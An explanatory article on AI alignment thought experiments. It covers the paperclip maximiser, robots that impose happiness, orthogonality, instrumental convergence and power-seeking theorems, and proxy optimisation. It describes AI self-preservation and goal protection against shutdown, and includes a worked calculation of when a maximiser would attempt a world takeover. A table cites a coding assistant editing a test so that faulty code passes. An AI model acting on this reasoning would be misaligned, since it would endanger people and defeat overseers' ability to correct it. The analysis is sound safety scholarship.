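# AI that pursues one goal at all costs and AI that imposes happiness

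## The two scenarios and the terms used to discuss them

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence that does what people want it to do. Two imagined failures recur in writing on the subject. In the first, a powerful system has a trivial goal, usually making paperclips, and uses up the Earth pursuing it. In the second, a powerful system has a goal that sounds kind, such as human happiness or safety, and achieves it by altering people or taking away their choices, whether or not they agree. Writers use the two cases to ask what would happen if a machine far more capable than any person pursued one goal without limit.

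### Bostrom's paperclips and false utopia

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described the two failures together in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper is about superintelligence, by which he meant an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything, including scientific discovery, good judgement and dealing with others. A chess computer does not qualify because it is good at only one thing. A corporation can do more than any single person, but it is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect.

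Bostrom first uses paperclips in the paper to illustrate how different a machine's motives might be from human ones. He thought it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as it could, and to resist any attempt to change that goal. He returns to the example when he lists what could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine, though not malicious, converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

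In Bostrom's second failure, a superintelligence might bring about a state of affairs that people would now judge desirable but that is in fact a "false utopia", in which things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost. Bostrom does not specify which things, or what goal the machine had. Compulsory happiness is only one possible example, but the same paper lists fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop. His later book, *Deep Utopia*, addresses a related question. The Decoder's *AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways* describes the book as exploring life after superintelligent machines have solved all problems and conquered all diseases.

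Both failures depend on the choice of goal, and Bostrom argued that an agent would tend to keep the first goal it was given. An agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time. If its top goal is X, and it expects that coming to want Y instead would make X less likely, it has no reason to change. Bostrom offered this partly as good news, since a machine that started out friendly would not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness. By the same reasoning, a machine built to make paperclips would keep that goal. He noted that the argument applies only to a system with a definite and clearly identified top goal, which human beings, with their competing drives and ideals, may not have. He thought designers should give a superintelligence such a goal so that its friendliness would last.

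The scenarios were thought experiments, not forecasts. Bostrom called the paper a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas" and ended it by arguing for building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help reduce other dangers such as war fought with advanced nanotechnology. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, explain that paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build a machine with that goal and because the goal stirs little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. A thought experiment of this kind can show that certain assumptions lead to a certain outcome, but not how probable the assumptions are.

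The lesson of the paperclip case is disputed, and accounts of its origin vary. Successive versions of the LessWrong entry credit the idea to Bostrom's paper, then to conversations between Bostrom and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, then to a message by Yudkowsky on a mailing list. Yudkowsky has since said that the case was meant to describe a machine that people give some other goal, but whose internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary from outside, such as making tiny molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips. He says it was never about a badly chosen instruction. Researchers call it a failure of outer alignment when people choose the wrong goal, and a failure of inner alignment when they choose the right goal but the system does not come to hold it. Bostrom's 2003 text, in which programmers design the goal system badly, fits the outer reading better.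 More careful wording might prevent the failure in Bostrom's version but would not prevent the one in Yudkowsky's.

### Williamson's humanoids

The scenario of an AI that imposes happiness is much older than Bostrom's paper. In July 1947, Astounding Science Fiction printed "With Folded Hands", a story by the American writer Jack Williamson about robots that protect people until the people have nothing left to do.

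Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in the town of Two Rivers. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new shop staffed by sleek black robots called humanoids, all controlled by a single brain on a distant planet. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They offer every household a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for service. Underhill replies that he would rather run his own business and support his own family, but a humanoid tells him that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, since people no longer need to look after themselves. He drives home in a rage and runs a stop light. The humanoid that catches up with him is polite and has no interest in punishing him. It says that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that a humanoid will soon drive every car.

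The restrictions spread until they cover anything "dangerous, exciting, or new", in the words of the Kirkus review of *The Humanoids*, the novel that grew out of the story. The humanoids operate on the brains of people who resist, to make them happy too. Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids after weapons based on his own discoveries destroyed his planet in a war. Sledge tries to stop them and fails. After surgery, he remembers nothing of his former life and says he is content. Underhill goes home and sits with his hands folded.

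The directive includes both "obey" and "guard", and much of the horror comes from the way the duty to guard overrides the duty to obey. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads the story as a reply to Isaac Asimov, whose Three Laws of Robotics had appeared in the same magazine five years earlier and had made the essentially benevolent robot a familiar and reassuring figure. Williamson kept the benevolence but looked at it from another angle, rather than going back to the murderous machines of earlier fiction.

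In McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), Williamson recalled his working theme, that the perfect machine would prove "perfectly destructive", and traced the story's emotional force to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch. His mother, afraid of scorpions and mountain lions, kept him in a crib for too long, and he came away with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection". He also told McCaffery that he had meant to end the later novel with the humanoids victorious, told from the viewpoint of people they had brainwashed into thinking themselves happy. That ending would have been very close to a false utopia as its inhabitants might experience it.

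### Terms

Writers on these scenarios use several everyday words in narrower senses. The table gives the ones that matter most.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The quantity that designers build or train a system to increase | The number of paperclips in existence |
| Maximiser | A system that picks whichever available action gives the highest expected value of its objective | A trading program that always places the order with the highest expected profit |
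| Proxy | A measurable stand-in for what people want | Exam marks, as a stand-in for learning |
| Final goal | What a system pursues for its own sake | Paperclips, for the paperclip machine |
| Instrumental goal | What a system pursues because it helps with something else | Money, if the machine needs to buy wire |
| Perverse instantiation | Bostrom's name for meeting a goal as stated in a way its authors would reject | Guarding people from harm by forbidding them to drive |
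| Ordinary misalignment | The failures that current systems show: exploited rewards, wrongly generalised goals, flattery and inconsistent errors | A coding assistant edits a test so that faulty code passes |

"Maximiser" has an exact sense. For each action *a* that is open to it, the system estimates the probability P(*o* | *a*) of every possible outcome *o*, multiplies it by U(*o*), the value of the objective in that outcome, and adds up the products:

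EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose one plan yields a million paperclips for certain, while another has a one in a hundred chance of yielding a billion and otherwise yields none. The expected values are one million and ten million, so the maximiser takes the second plan, although it will probably end up with nothing. Under this rule, a million paperclips doesn't count as enough unless the designers write that into U.

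People also have both final and instrumental goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom gave the example of filing taxes, which people do to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want. We wouldn't normally say they have a drive to fill out the return. He also argued that very different final goals call for some of the same instrumental ones, a claim he named instrumental convergence.

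"Perverse instantiation" fits Williamson's story better than it fits some versions of the paperclip case. The term applies when someone states a goal and gets literally what they asked for. If Yudkowsky's account is right, nobody asked for squiggles, so the term does not fit that version.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argued in the 2012 paper that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, and it is his reply to the objection that nothing as clever as the paperclip machine would devote itself to something so silly. The name comes from geometry, where "orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence is one axis of a graph and final goals are the other, more or less every point on the graph stands for a possible agent.

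The thesis depends on what "intelligence" means. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) says people resist it because they assume that intelligent people are also wise and benevolent. Bostrom uses the word to mean only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. These skills can serve any goal. The ability that finds the fastest way to develop a vaccine would also find the fastest way to count every grain of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island he uses in one of his examples.

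Some philosophers hold that moral knowledge motivates anyone who has it, which seems to conflict with the thesis. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover that making paperclips does not justify destroying a planet, and would act differently as a result. One answer is David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate action, which always requires some desire. Bostrom thinks this view supports the thesis, but he does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might even work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire.

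Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains normally, except those that fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner, which is all the thesis means by intelligence. The reply works under that definition, but it leaves open whether the systems people actually build will plan very well while having no grasp of, or no interest in, what makes a goal worth having.

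The thesis is therefore weaker than its reputation suggests. It is about which agents are possible, and does not imply that engineers are likely to build a strange one. Even as a claim about possibility, it has exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also does not imply that designers can easily give an agent any goal they like, whether an arbitrary goal or one that respects human beings, as Bostrom notes in a footnote.

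The orthogonality thesis does not imply that advanced systems are unpredictable. Bostrom thought that one might foresee a system's conduct from what competent designers wanted it to do, from the human brain that engineers had copied to make it, or from the instrumental goals that most final goals share. He also said that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build in than human-like values. But that is a separate claim about engineering, and he made it before developers began building general-purpose systems by training them on vast quantities of human writing.

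The thesis counters the objection that a very intelligent system must also be sensible about its goals. This applies to the humanoids as much as to the paperclip machine. A system might understand perfectly well that people would hate what it was about to do to them, and do it anyway, because their approval was never part of its objective.

### Where the scenarios part

Each scenario requires a fixed objective, strong optimisation and great power. If people could revise the objective, they would do so when the first factory was built over a town or the first driver lost his car. If the system aimed for a good result instead of the best one, it would stop at a warehouse full of paperclips. A weak system with a bad goal would do little harm before somebody switched it off.

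Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be powerful because it would plan better than anyone else and invent better technology. He also argued that the step up from roughly human-level AI might take days rather than years, so the first superintelligence could have no rivals. He presented this as plausible and did not claim to have proved it. In Williamson's story, the humanoids get their power from Sledge's physics. Their goal is fixed because Sledge, with good intentions, designed them so that nobody could misuse them, which also prevents anyone, including him, from correcting them.

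The scenarios differ in the role people play in the AI's objective. The paperclip machine's objective does not include people, so they are relevant only as material or as obstacles that might switch it off. A given number of paperclips scores the same however many people are alive. The machine typically engages in resource capture, which means taking matter, energy, money or control because they serve its final goal.

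The humanoids' objective is entirely about people, which gives them every reason to keep people alive, fed and out of danger, and to keep working on people until they are satisfactory. The humanoids practise imposed happiness, which means raising people's measured or felt wellbeing without their consent, by altering them or removing their choices.

This makes the second failure harder to catch. Few people would knowingly approve a plan to cover the Earth in paperclip factories, but most committees would approve a directive to keep people safe. The usual signs of failure may also disappear as the failure proceeds. People in the path of the paperclip machine would presumably object until they died. Sledge has no complaints after his operation, so anyone who surveyed his satisfaction would count him as a success.

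## Why one open-ended goal leads to taking every resource

According to one argument, a powerful enough machine told to make as many paperclips as possible would try to take over the world, even though nobody asked it to. The machine is a maximiser, so if more clips always count for more, it never reaches a number at which it has reason to stop. It compares plans that leave it with one factory against plans that leave it with every factory, and chooses the plan with the highest expected number of clips.

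### The odds of a takeover

Suppose the machine has two options. It can stay in its factory, where it will make 10⁹ clips for certain. Or it can try to seize the world's industry, which yields 10¹⁵ clips if it succeeds. If it fails, its operators shut it down after a single clip. Let *p* be the probability of success and U(*n*) the value the machine places on *n* clips. The attempt is the better choice when

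*p* × U(10¹⁵) + (1 − *p*) × U(1) > U(10⁹)

The simplest utility function is the number of clips, so each clip adds as much utility as the one before. The attempt then has higher expected utility than not trying whenever *p* is above (10⁹ − 1)/(10¹⁵ − 1), or about one in a million. A machine that estimated its chance of success at one in a thousand would go ahead, although it would almost certainly end up switched off.

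If utility is instead the logarithm of the number, each tenfold increase adds the same amount. In base 10, staying is worth 9, success 15 and failure 0. The attempt has higher expected utility than staying only if 15*p* is greater than 9, which requires a chance of success above 60%.

| Value placed on *n* clips | Staying | Success | Failure | The attempt pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
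| *n* | 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 1 | about one in a million |
| log₁₀ *n* | 9 | 15 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 if *n* is at least 10⁹, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

The first two machines always prefer more paperclips to fewer, so they disagree only about gambles. To predict whether a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible will attempt a takeover, we therefore need to know the shape of its utility function and its chances of succeeding.

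The logarithm gives limited protection. If success brought 10³⁰ clips, the threshold would fall from 60% to 30%. Even at 60%, a machine that put its chances at 50% would stay in the factory for now, but it would have good reason to spend its time there improving them. The example also assumes that the machine would lose a great deal by failing. If the operators just sent it back to work after a failed attempt, it would lose nothing by failing, and any chance of success would be reason enough to try.

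### Survival, fixed goals and supplies

A takeover is the extreme case of more general tendencies. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have these tendencies, which he called drives, unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. They include protecting themselves from harm, protecting their goals from modification, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

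His favourite example is a chess robot. A robot that is switched off plays no chess, so if its goal is to play good chess, it should try not to be switched off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew followed this easily, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it. The robot would avoid being switched off because that option scores badly when it compares its options, and it doesn't need to fear death or value its own existence to reach that result.

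The same comparison gives it a reason to protect its goal, as Bostrom had argued in 2003. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom added that for software, protecting the goal may matter more than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when somebody deletes one copy, if the others keep pursuing the same goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro expected such systems to spread their copies over a wide area for safety. Each copy would usually still protect itself, because it could be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

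There are exceptions. Bostrom pointed out that an agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because nobody would deal with it otherwise. It might also discard part of its goal if storing that part took more resources than it was ever likely to be worth.

Bostrom argued that there is no basis for assuming a machine with no social life would have no use for great wealth, even though much of people's desire for more than they need to live is about status. With mature technology, a machine could turn matter and energy into computers, backup copies or defences, which would help with almost any goal. Distance would be little obstacle, because launching a single spacecraft able to build copies of itself from local materials could start a process that spread across much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could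 use the rest of the cosmos to calculate better plans for the planet and to guard it.

He attached conditions to this claim. An agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it has no easy way to expand, if its rivals are equally strong, or if they have already claimed the available resources. He expected unlimited acquisition from a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious opposition. In the takeover example, this is a machine that is almost certain to succeed.

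*Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that such stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker argues that despots want to dominate because natural selection shaped their brains that way, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom agrees with that last point, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. But the chess robot has a reason to keep people away from the switch even though it has no wish to dominate anyone. Pinker's objection counts against the idea that intelligence brings a love of power, but it doesn't address the idea that power is useful.

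### Why a finite target may not help

Suppose the designers try to fix the problem by asking for a fixed number of clips, such as a million. They assign a value of 1 to any outcome with at least a million good clips and 0 to any other. The machine makes a million clips, counts them, and is 99.9% sure it has succeeded. If it stops there, the expected value is 0.999.

But its camera may be faulty, or some of the clips may be too bent to qualify. Suppose it can build a better inspection line, replace whatever fails, and become 99.99% sure. The expected value rises to 0.9999. The gain is tiny, but nothing outweighs it, because the machine's objective gives no weight to the steel, electricity or land it uses. The machine can then build more inspection lines to reduce the remaining doubt. If each round, including the first, removes nine-tenths of that doubt, the gains are 0.0009, 0.00009, 0.000009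 and so on. Every gain is above zero, though together they never add up to more than 0.001.

Bostrom made this argument in a footnote about an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and keeps testing them, acquiring more resources to run the tests. In his 2014 book he called the general pattern "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI pursuing some goal turns most of the available resources into infrastructure, harming people in the process. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts an older example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He imagined a machine with a finite goal, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics), that consumes the Earth to build supercomputers for the search.

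The argument depends on expansion being safe for the machine. If the machine is already 99.9% confident that it has met its target, a takeover can raise that confidence by at most 0.1 percentage points. If it would lose its existing clips in a failed takeover, it should attempt one only when it is more than 99.9% sure of winning. A finite target therefore removes the reason for a reckless gamble, but the machine still has reason to expand when nobody would notice or be able to resist. This is why the target gives the least protection against the most powerful machines.

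A penalty for effort would also stop the process. If each round of checking lowered the machine's score by 0.00001 on its own scale of value, the first two rounds would be worth it and the third would not. But the designers would have to set a penalty for using each thing they did not want it to use. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that goals with short time horizons, and goals that take few resources to fulfil, should also make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive than getting on with the job. Other researchers would change the decision rule, by having a system accept any good-enough result (satisficing) or choose at random among its better plans (quantilisation).

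### Putting the argument into mathematics

Omohundro and Bostrom argued mostly in words, while Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a model in which an agent acts on a universe divided into regions. The agent has a stock of resources that it uses for actions in the regions, and some actions yield more resources than they consume. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region.

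Suppose the state of some region, perhaps the one where people live, makes no difference to the agent's utility. If the agent can take actions there that return at least as many resources as they use, and the resources gained would let it do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them, then every optimal strategy includes taking resources from that region. The agent still interferes if it cares a little about the region, as long as the resources gained are worth more elsewhere than Δ*u*, the most that the region's state can change its utility.

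They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits and divided into regions. The agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a bit, which ruins it for good and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent doesn't value one region, and the other regions contain enough 0s to flip, it burns all of that region's bits, or all but one.

The model gives reason to doubt that a superintelligence would leave humanity alone because space has so much more energy than the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the agent would pass over the Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. They find such a loss hard to believe, because each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The agent in the model also trades with people only as long as trade brings in more than force would. Other writers expect machines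 to cooperate because trade is profitable, but that is much less reassuring once people are no longer strong.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" calls its theorems "not mathematically difficult" and says they may seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's arguments convincing. The proofs also assume an agent that finds the best of all possible strategies, which no real system can do, so they show what a maximiser would do if it could find that strategy.

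*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) contains a better-known result. Suppose an agent is in a corridor with one room on the left and three on the right, and will stay forever in whichever room it picks. If the rewards in the four rooms are independent draws from the same distribution, the best room will be on the right three times out of four, so we can predict that the agent will probably turn right without knowing what it wants.

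Turner and his colleagues proved a general version for finite Markov decision processes, which are environments with a finite number of states. They measured an agent's power in a given state by how well it could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions. If one choice leaves open equivalents of all the options that another does, plus more, then it is optimal for most reward functions. Here "most" means a majority of the versions produced by shuffling the rewards among the outcomes. Being switched off normally leaves an agent with only one future, so under most reward functions a sufficiently patient agent does best to avoid it.

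This theorem also requires strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy and can see the whole state of its environment, that the reward depends on which states the agent reaches, and that the environment has the right symmetries. The result is about a share of all possible reward functions, but developers do not pick reward functions at random. A system trained on a reward also may not learn the policy that maximises it.

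### Gallow's case for divergence

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that Bostrom conflates the claim that resources, technology and so on would be useful to a superintelligence if it had them with the claim that it would be rational for the superintelligence to pursue them. Only the second claim is about how a machine would behave. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, an AI that only wanted to bring its owner a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

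Some people reply that acquiring resources would have little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent does not want, so anyone who calls the downsides small is already assuming something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open.

He then tests the convergence thesis by supposing that the agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In any one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, it is slightly more likely to prefer those that leave less to chance. An act certain to produce one outcome is worth as much to the agent as that outcome, which may be a great deal or very little. An act that might lead to any of a hundred outcomes is worth their average, which will usually be middling, and a middling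 option is seldom the best one. In one of his examples, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

This bias differs from the one Bostrom expected. Gallow suggests that an agent that makes itself more intelligent may leave more to chance, since it cannot foresee what it will choose afterwards. In sequences of decisions, he finds that agents tend to preserve their desires, as Bostrom expected, and to favour choices that allow more choices later. The second tendency resembles Turner's result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to seeking power or survival, though they may overlap in particular cases. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence is likely to end in catastrophe.

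Gallow also objects that much of the formal work describes outcomes without including the act that led to them. He thinks real decisions are different, because an agent can also care about how it reached an outcome. A machine calculating the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to conquer anyone. This objection doesn't change the result in the corridor example. Each room has only one way in, so three of the four possible endings are still on the right, and Gallow's own bias towards choices that allow more choices later also favours turning right. But turning right in a corridor takes nothing from anyone. A machine deciding whether to seize a power station may also have desires about the seizure itself, and if its desires are random, these could favour the seizure or oppose it.

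Gallow's argument is a good reason to doubt that nearly every possible goal leads to resource capture, but it offers little reassurance about the paperclip machine. The machine's objective counts clips regardless of how they came about, and the only cost under that objective is clips not made, so the takeover calculation applies in full. The argument therefore makes it more important to ask which goals developers are likely to produce. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires would be random unless somebody designed them carefully, but he acknowledges that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary.

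### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a related objection from his experience of training models. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* sets out the modern form of the power-seeking argument. According to this argument, developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing apps and designing drugs. Gaining power helps with many of them, so the model learns either to seek power for its own sake or to reason about every task in a way that leads to seeking power. It then does the same in the real world.

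Amodei thinks this is "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that its proponents mistake for a proof. He also thinks people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories like this turn out to be wrong. He rejects the assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it by calculating consequences. In his view, models first learn from human writing and absorb a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from it. He believes later training mostly selects among these personas rather than giving the model a wholly new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model does not have to work out the method from the goal.

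Amodei accepts what he calls a more moderate version of the worry about advanced AI, in which models develop strange behaviours for many reasons and some of these behaviours are persistent and destructive. A model might take moral ideas to an extreme, or imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it has read. It might also seek power because it has picked up the personality of somebody who enjoys power, without calculating that power would be useful. But he denies that one can show from first principles that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable.

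Critics replied that nobody had assumed a single goal. Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, says that writers gave the imaginary superintelligence one goal only because that is easier to explain. It would act the same way if it wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred things with different weights. For example, suppose the machine in the factory also makes staples, and a takeover would multiply its output of both by a million. If its utility is a weighted sum of the two, a takeover attempt is still worth making when the chance of success is about one in a million.

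The extra goals do matter if one of them conflicts with taking over. If the machine also gives weight to leaving people in control of their own affairs, the result depends on how large that weight is compared with the gains from taking over. This is the Δ*u* condition in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem. Mowshowitz allows for this when he writes that power is useful for any goal "it does not directly contradict".

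Yudkowsky's reply addresses the word "single" in Amodei's sentence but not the rest of it. A programming agent might choose whatever action makes it most likely that the software gets written, and seizing a data centre would then be one of the options it considers. Or training might have shaped it to do the things good programmers do. Such an agent could understand the argument for seizing the data centre and still go on writing code. Amodei claims that current models are much more like the second agent, and testing that claim requires experiments on those models.

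Mowshowitz accepts that current models are psychologically complex, but he expects more advanced ones to lose this complexity. He thinks it is a way of coping with limitations, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would "get over it" and in effect act optimally, much as people do when they become very advanced in some narrow field. He adds that an AI that followed an ethics of virtue or duty, rather than calculating consequences, might also conclude that it ought to grow more powerful. His evidence for these predictions is mainly the comparison with human experts. Amodei himself gives him some support by observing that models become more coherent over time as they take on longer tasks. But a system can become more coherent without coming to care only about results. A good accountant, for example, is extremely consistent, in large part about following rules on what she may not do with the money.

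## What happens to the values an objective leaves out

A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has almost nothing in its objective that people care about. Most objectives that people write are better and include some of what people want, but they omit things that are hard to measure or that nobody thought of. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions under which a system uses up the omitted values to improve the included ones, instead of leaving them alone.

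### A model with shared resources

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them, as a proxy for the person's true utility. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, and once those are fully used, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually raises the proxy as high as possible. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

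Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. True utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with every other pair, and in each case utility ends up below its starting point.

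The arithmetic is easier to follow if the objective includes only revenue. Suppose no attribute can go below zero, and count the units of attention each one uses. An attribute with *x* units then contributes √*x* to utility, and there are 100 units to share. At the start, each attribute has 10 units and the other 60 are unused. The system gives revenue the unused units first, then takes all the units from the other three attributes.

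| Stage | Units for revenue | Units for each of the other three | Utility with square roots | Utility with base-10 logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 60 units unused | 10 | 10 | 12.6 | 4.0 |
| No unused units left | 70 | 10 | 17.9 | 4.8 |
| Other attributes halved | 85 | 5 | 15.9 | 4.0 |
| Other attributes almost gone | 97 | 1 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| Other attributes gone | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | falls without limit |
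| Even split, for comparison | 25 | 25 | 20.0 | 5.6 |

Utility starts to fall because of diminishing returns. An extra unit adds about 0.16 to utility when an attribute has 10 units, but only about 0.06 when it has 70. Once the unused units are gone, each unit the system moves to revenue therefore adds about 0.06 to people's utility and takes away about 0.16, but the objective includes only the gain.

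With square roots, the loss is limited, because an attribute with no units contributes zero and revenue still contributes 10. With logarithms, the loss grows without limit as the attribute approaches zero. The attribute contributes 0 at one unit, −2 at a hundredth of a unit and −4 at a ten-thousandth, and no amount of revenue can make up for this. Which curve is more realistic depends on the attribute, since people could get by with very little variety in their news feeds but not with very little food.

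### When utility must fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under two conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or lower, however low we set *u*. The proxy only has to be continuous and to increase with each attribute it includes. The first condition is that, for any *u*, the possible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

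The proof starts from a state with the highest proxy score among those with utility of at least *u*, which exists because the set is compact. From there, the robot can take a little from an omitted attribute and give it to one in the objective, provided the omitted attribute can still fall. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least *u*, so its own utility must be below *u*. A robot that keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum must therefore eventually leave the acceptable states.

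The first condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy that a robot could maximize while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The condition usually holds when each attribute gives diminishing returns, as in the example.

Revenue rises throughout the example, even after utility begins to fall, so tracking revenue would not reveal the decline. A team that tested the system while it still had unused units to take would see a real improvement and might reasonably decide to give it more freedom. Comparing current utility with its starting level would not help much either, because with square roots, utility stays above that level until the other three attributes have lost more than 90% of their units.

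This delay depends on what the system takes first. If it stripped the other attributes before touching the unused units, utility would drop at once from 12.6 to 6.3, and somebody would probably notice. But starting with what nobody is using will often be easier, because people defend what they use.

The theorem applies whether the objective is paperclips or pleasure, because it does not depend on what the attributes are. If the objective includes only paperclips, the omitted attributes might include food and living space, and the shared resource might be land. If it includes only pleasure, they might include friendship, knowledge and making one's own decisions, and the shared resource might be the hours in a person's life. Pleasure matters far more to people than paperclips do, so utility might rise for longer. But it would still end up lower than it began if no amount of pleasure could replace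 the omitted values.

### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, exam marks are a fair guide to learning until teachers start teaching only what is in the exam.

How badly a proxy fails depends on how common its large errors are. Researchers treat the goal as the proxy plus an error, and study what happens to the goal when the proxy score is extremely high. If extremely large errors are rare compared with extremely good outcomes, high scores mostly go to good outcomes. As large errors become more common, the link between proxy and goal weakens until further optimisation is useless, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* calls weak Goodhart, and then harmful, which it calls strong Goodhart. For example,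 a teacher who uses a test to pick the best of 30 pupils will probably pick a good one, but a machine that searches a billion possible answer sheets for the highest mark may find one that exploits a misprint in the marking scheme.

A measure can also remain useful after it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) includes a case with no Goodhart effect, in which the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. So knowing that a system is optimising a proxy is not enough to conclude that the result will be bad. One also has to know how the proxy and the goal diverge at extreme values.

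### Objectives that leave nothing out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that omit whole attributes. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's criticism that this is too narrow, since a proxy might include everything people value but in a simplified way.

In one of their models, Cross and colleagues suppose that trainers can limit the share of states on which an agent's values differ from people's. Their example is a railway junction whose two switches give four settings, one of which makes two trains crash. People rate the crash at 0 and the best setting at 0.9. An agent could agree with people about the other three settings but rate the crash at 1.0, and it would then cause the crash. In general, if people consider no state perfect, a single mistaken rating can make an unlimited optimiser choose the worst state.

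This result shows that such a mistake could pass the trainers' test, but it doesn't estimate how probable the mistake is. An agent that wrongly rated the best setting at 1.0 would have made just as many mistakes and would still do exactly what people wanted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers every incomplete proxy, while Cross and colleagues show only that some dangerous proxies would pass the test.

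An objective can also fail by rewarding something extra. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied what happens when an objective gives some reward for an instrumental goal. Their environment has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, worth 0. To reach the goal state, worth a large reward M, it must pass through an intermediate state worth −1. After the goal state, it returns to the common state.

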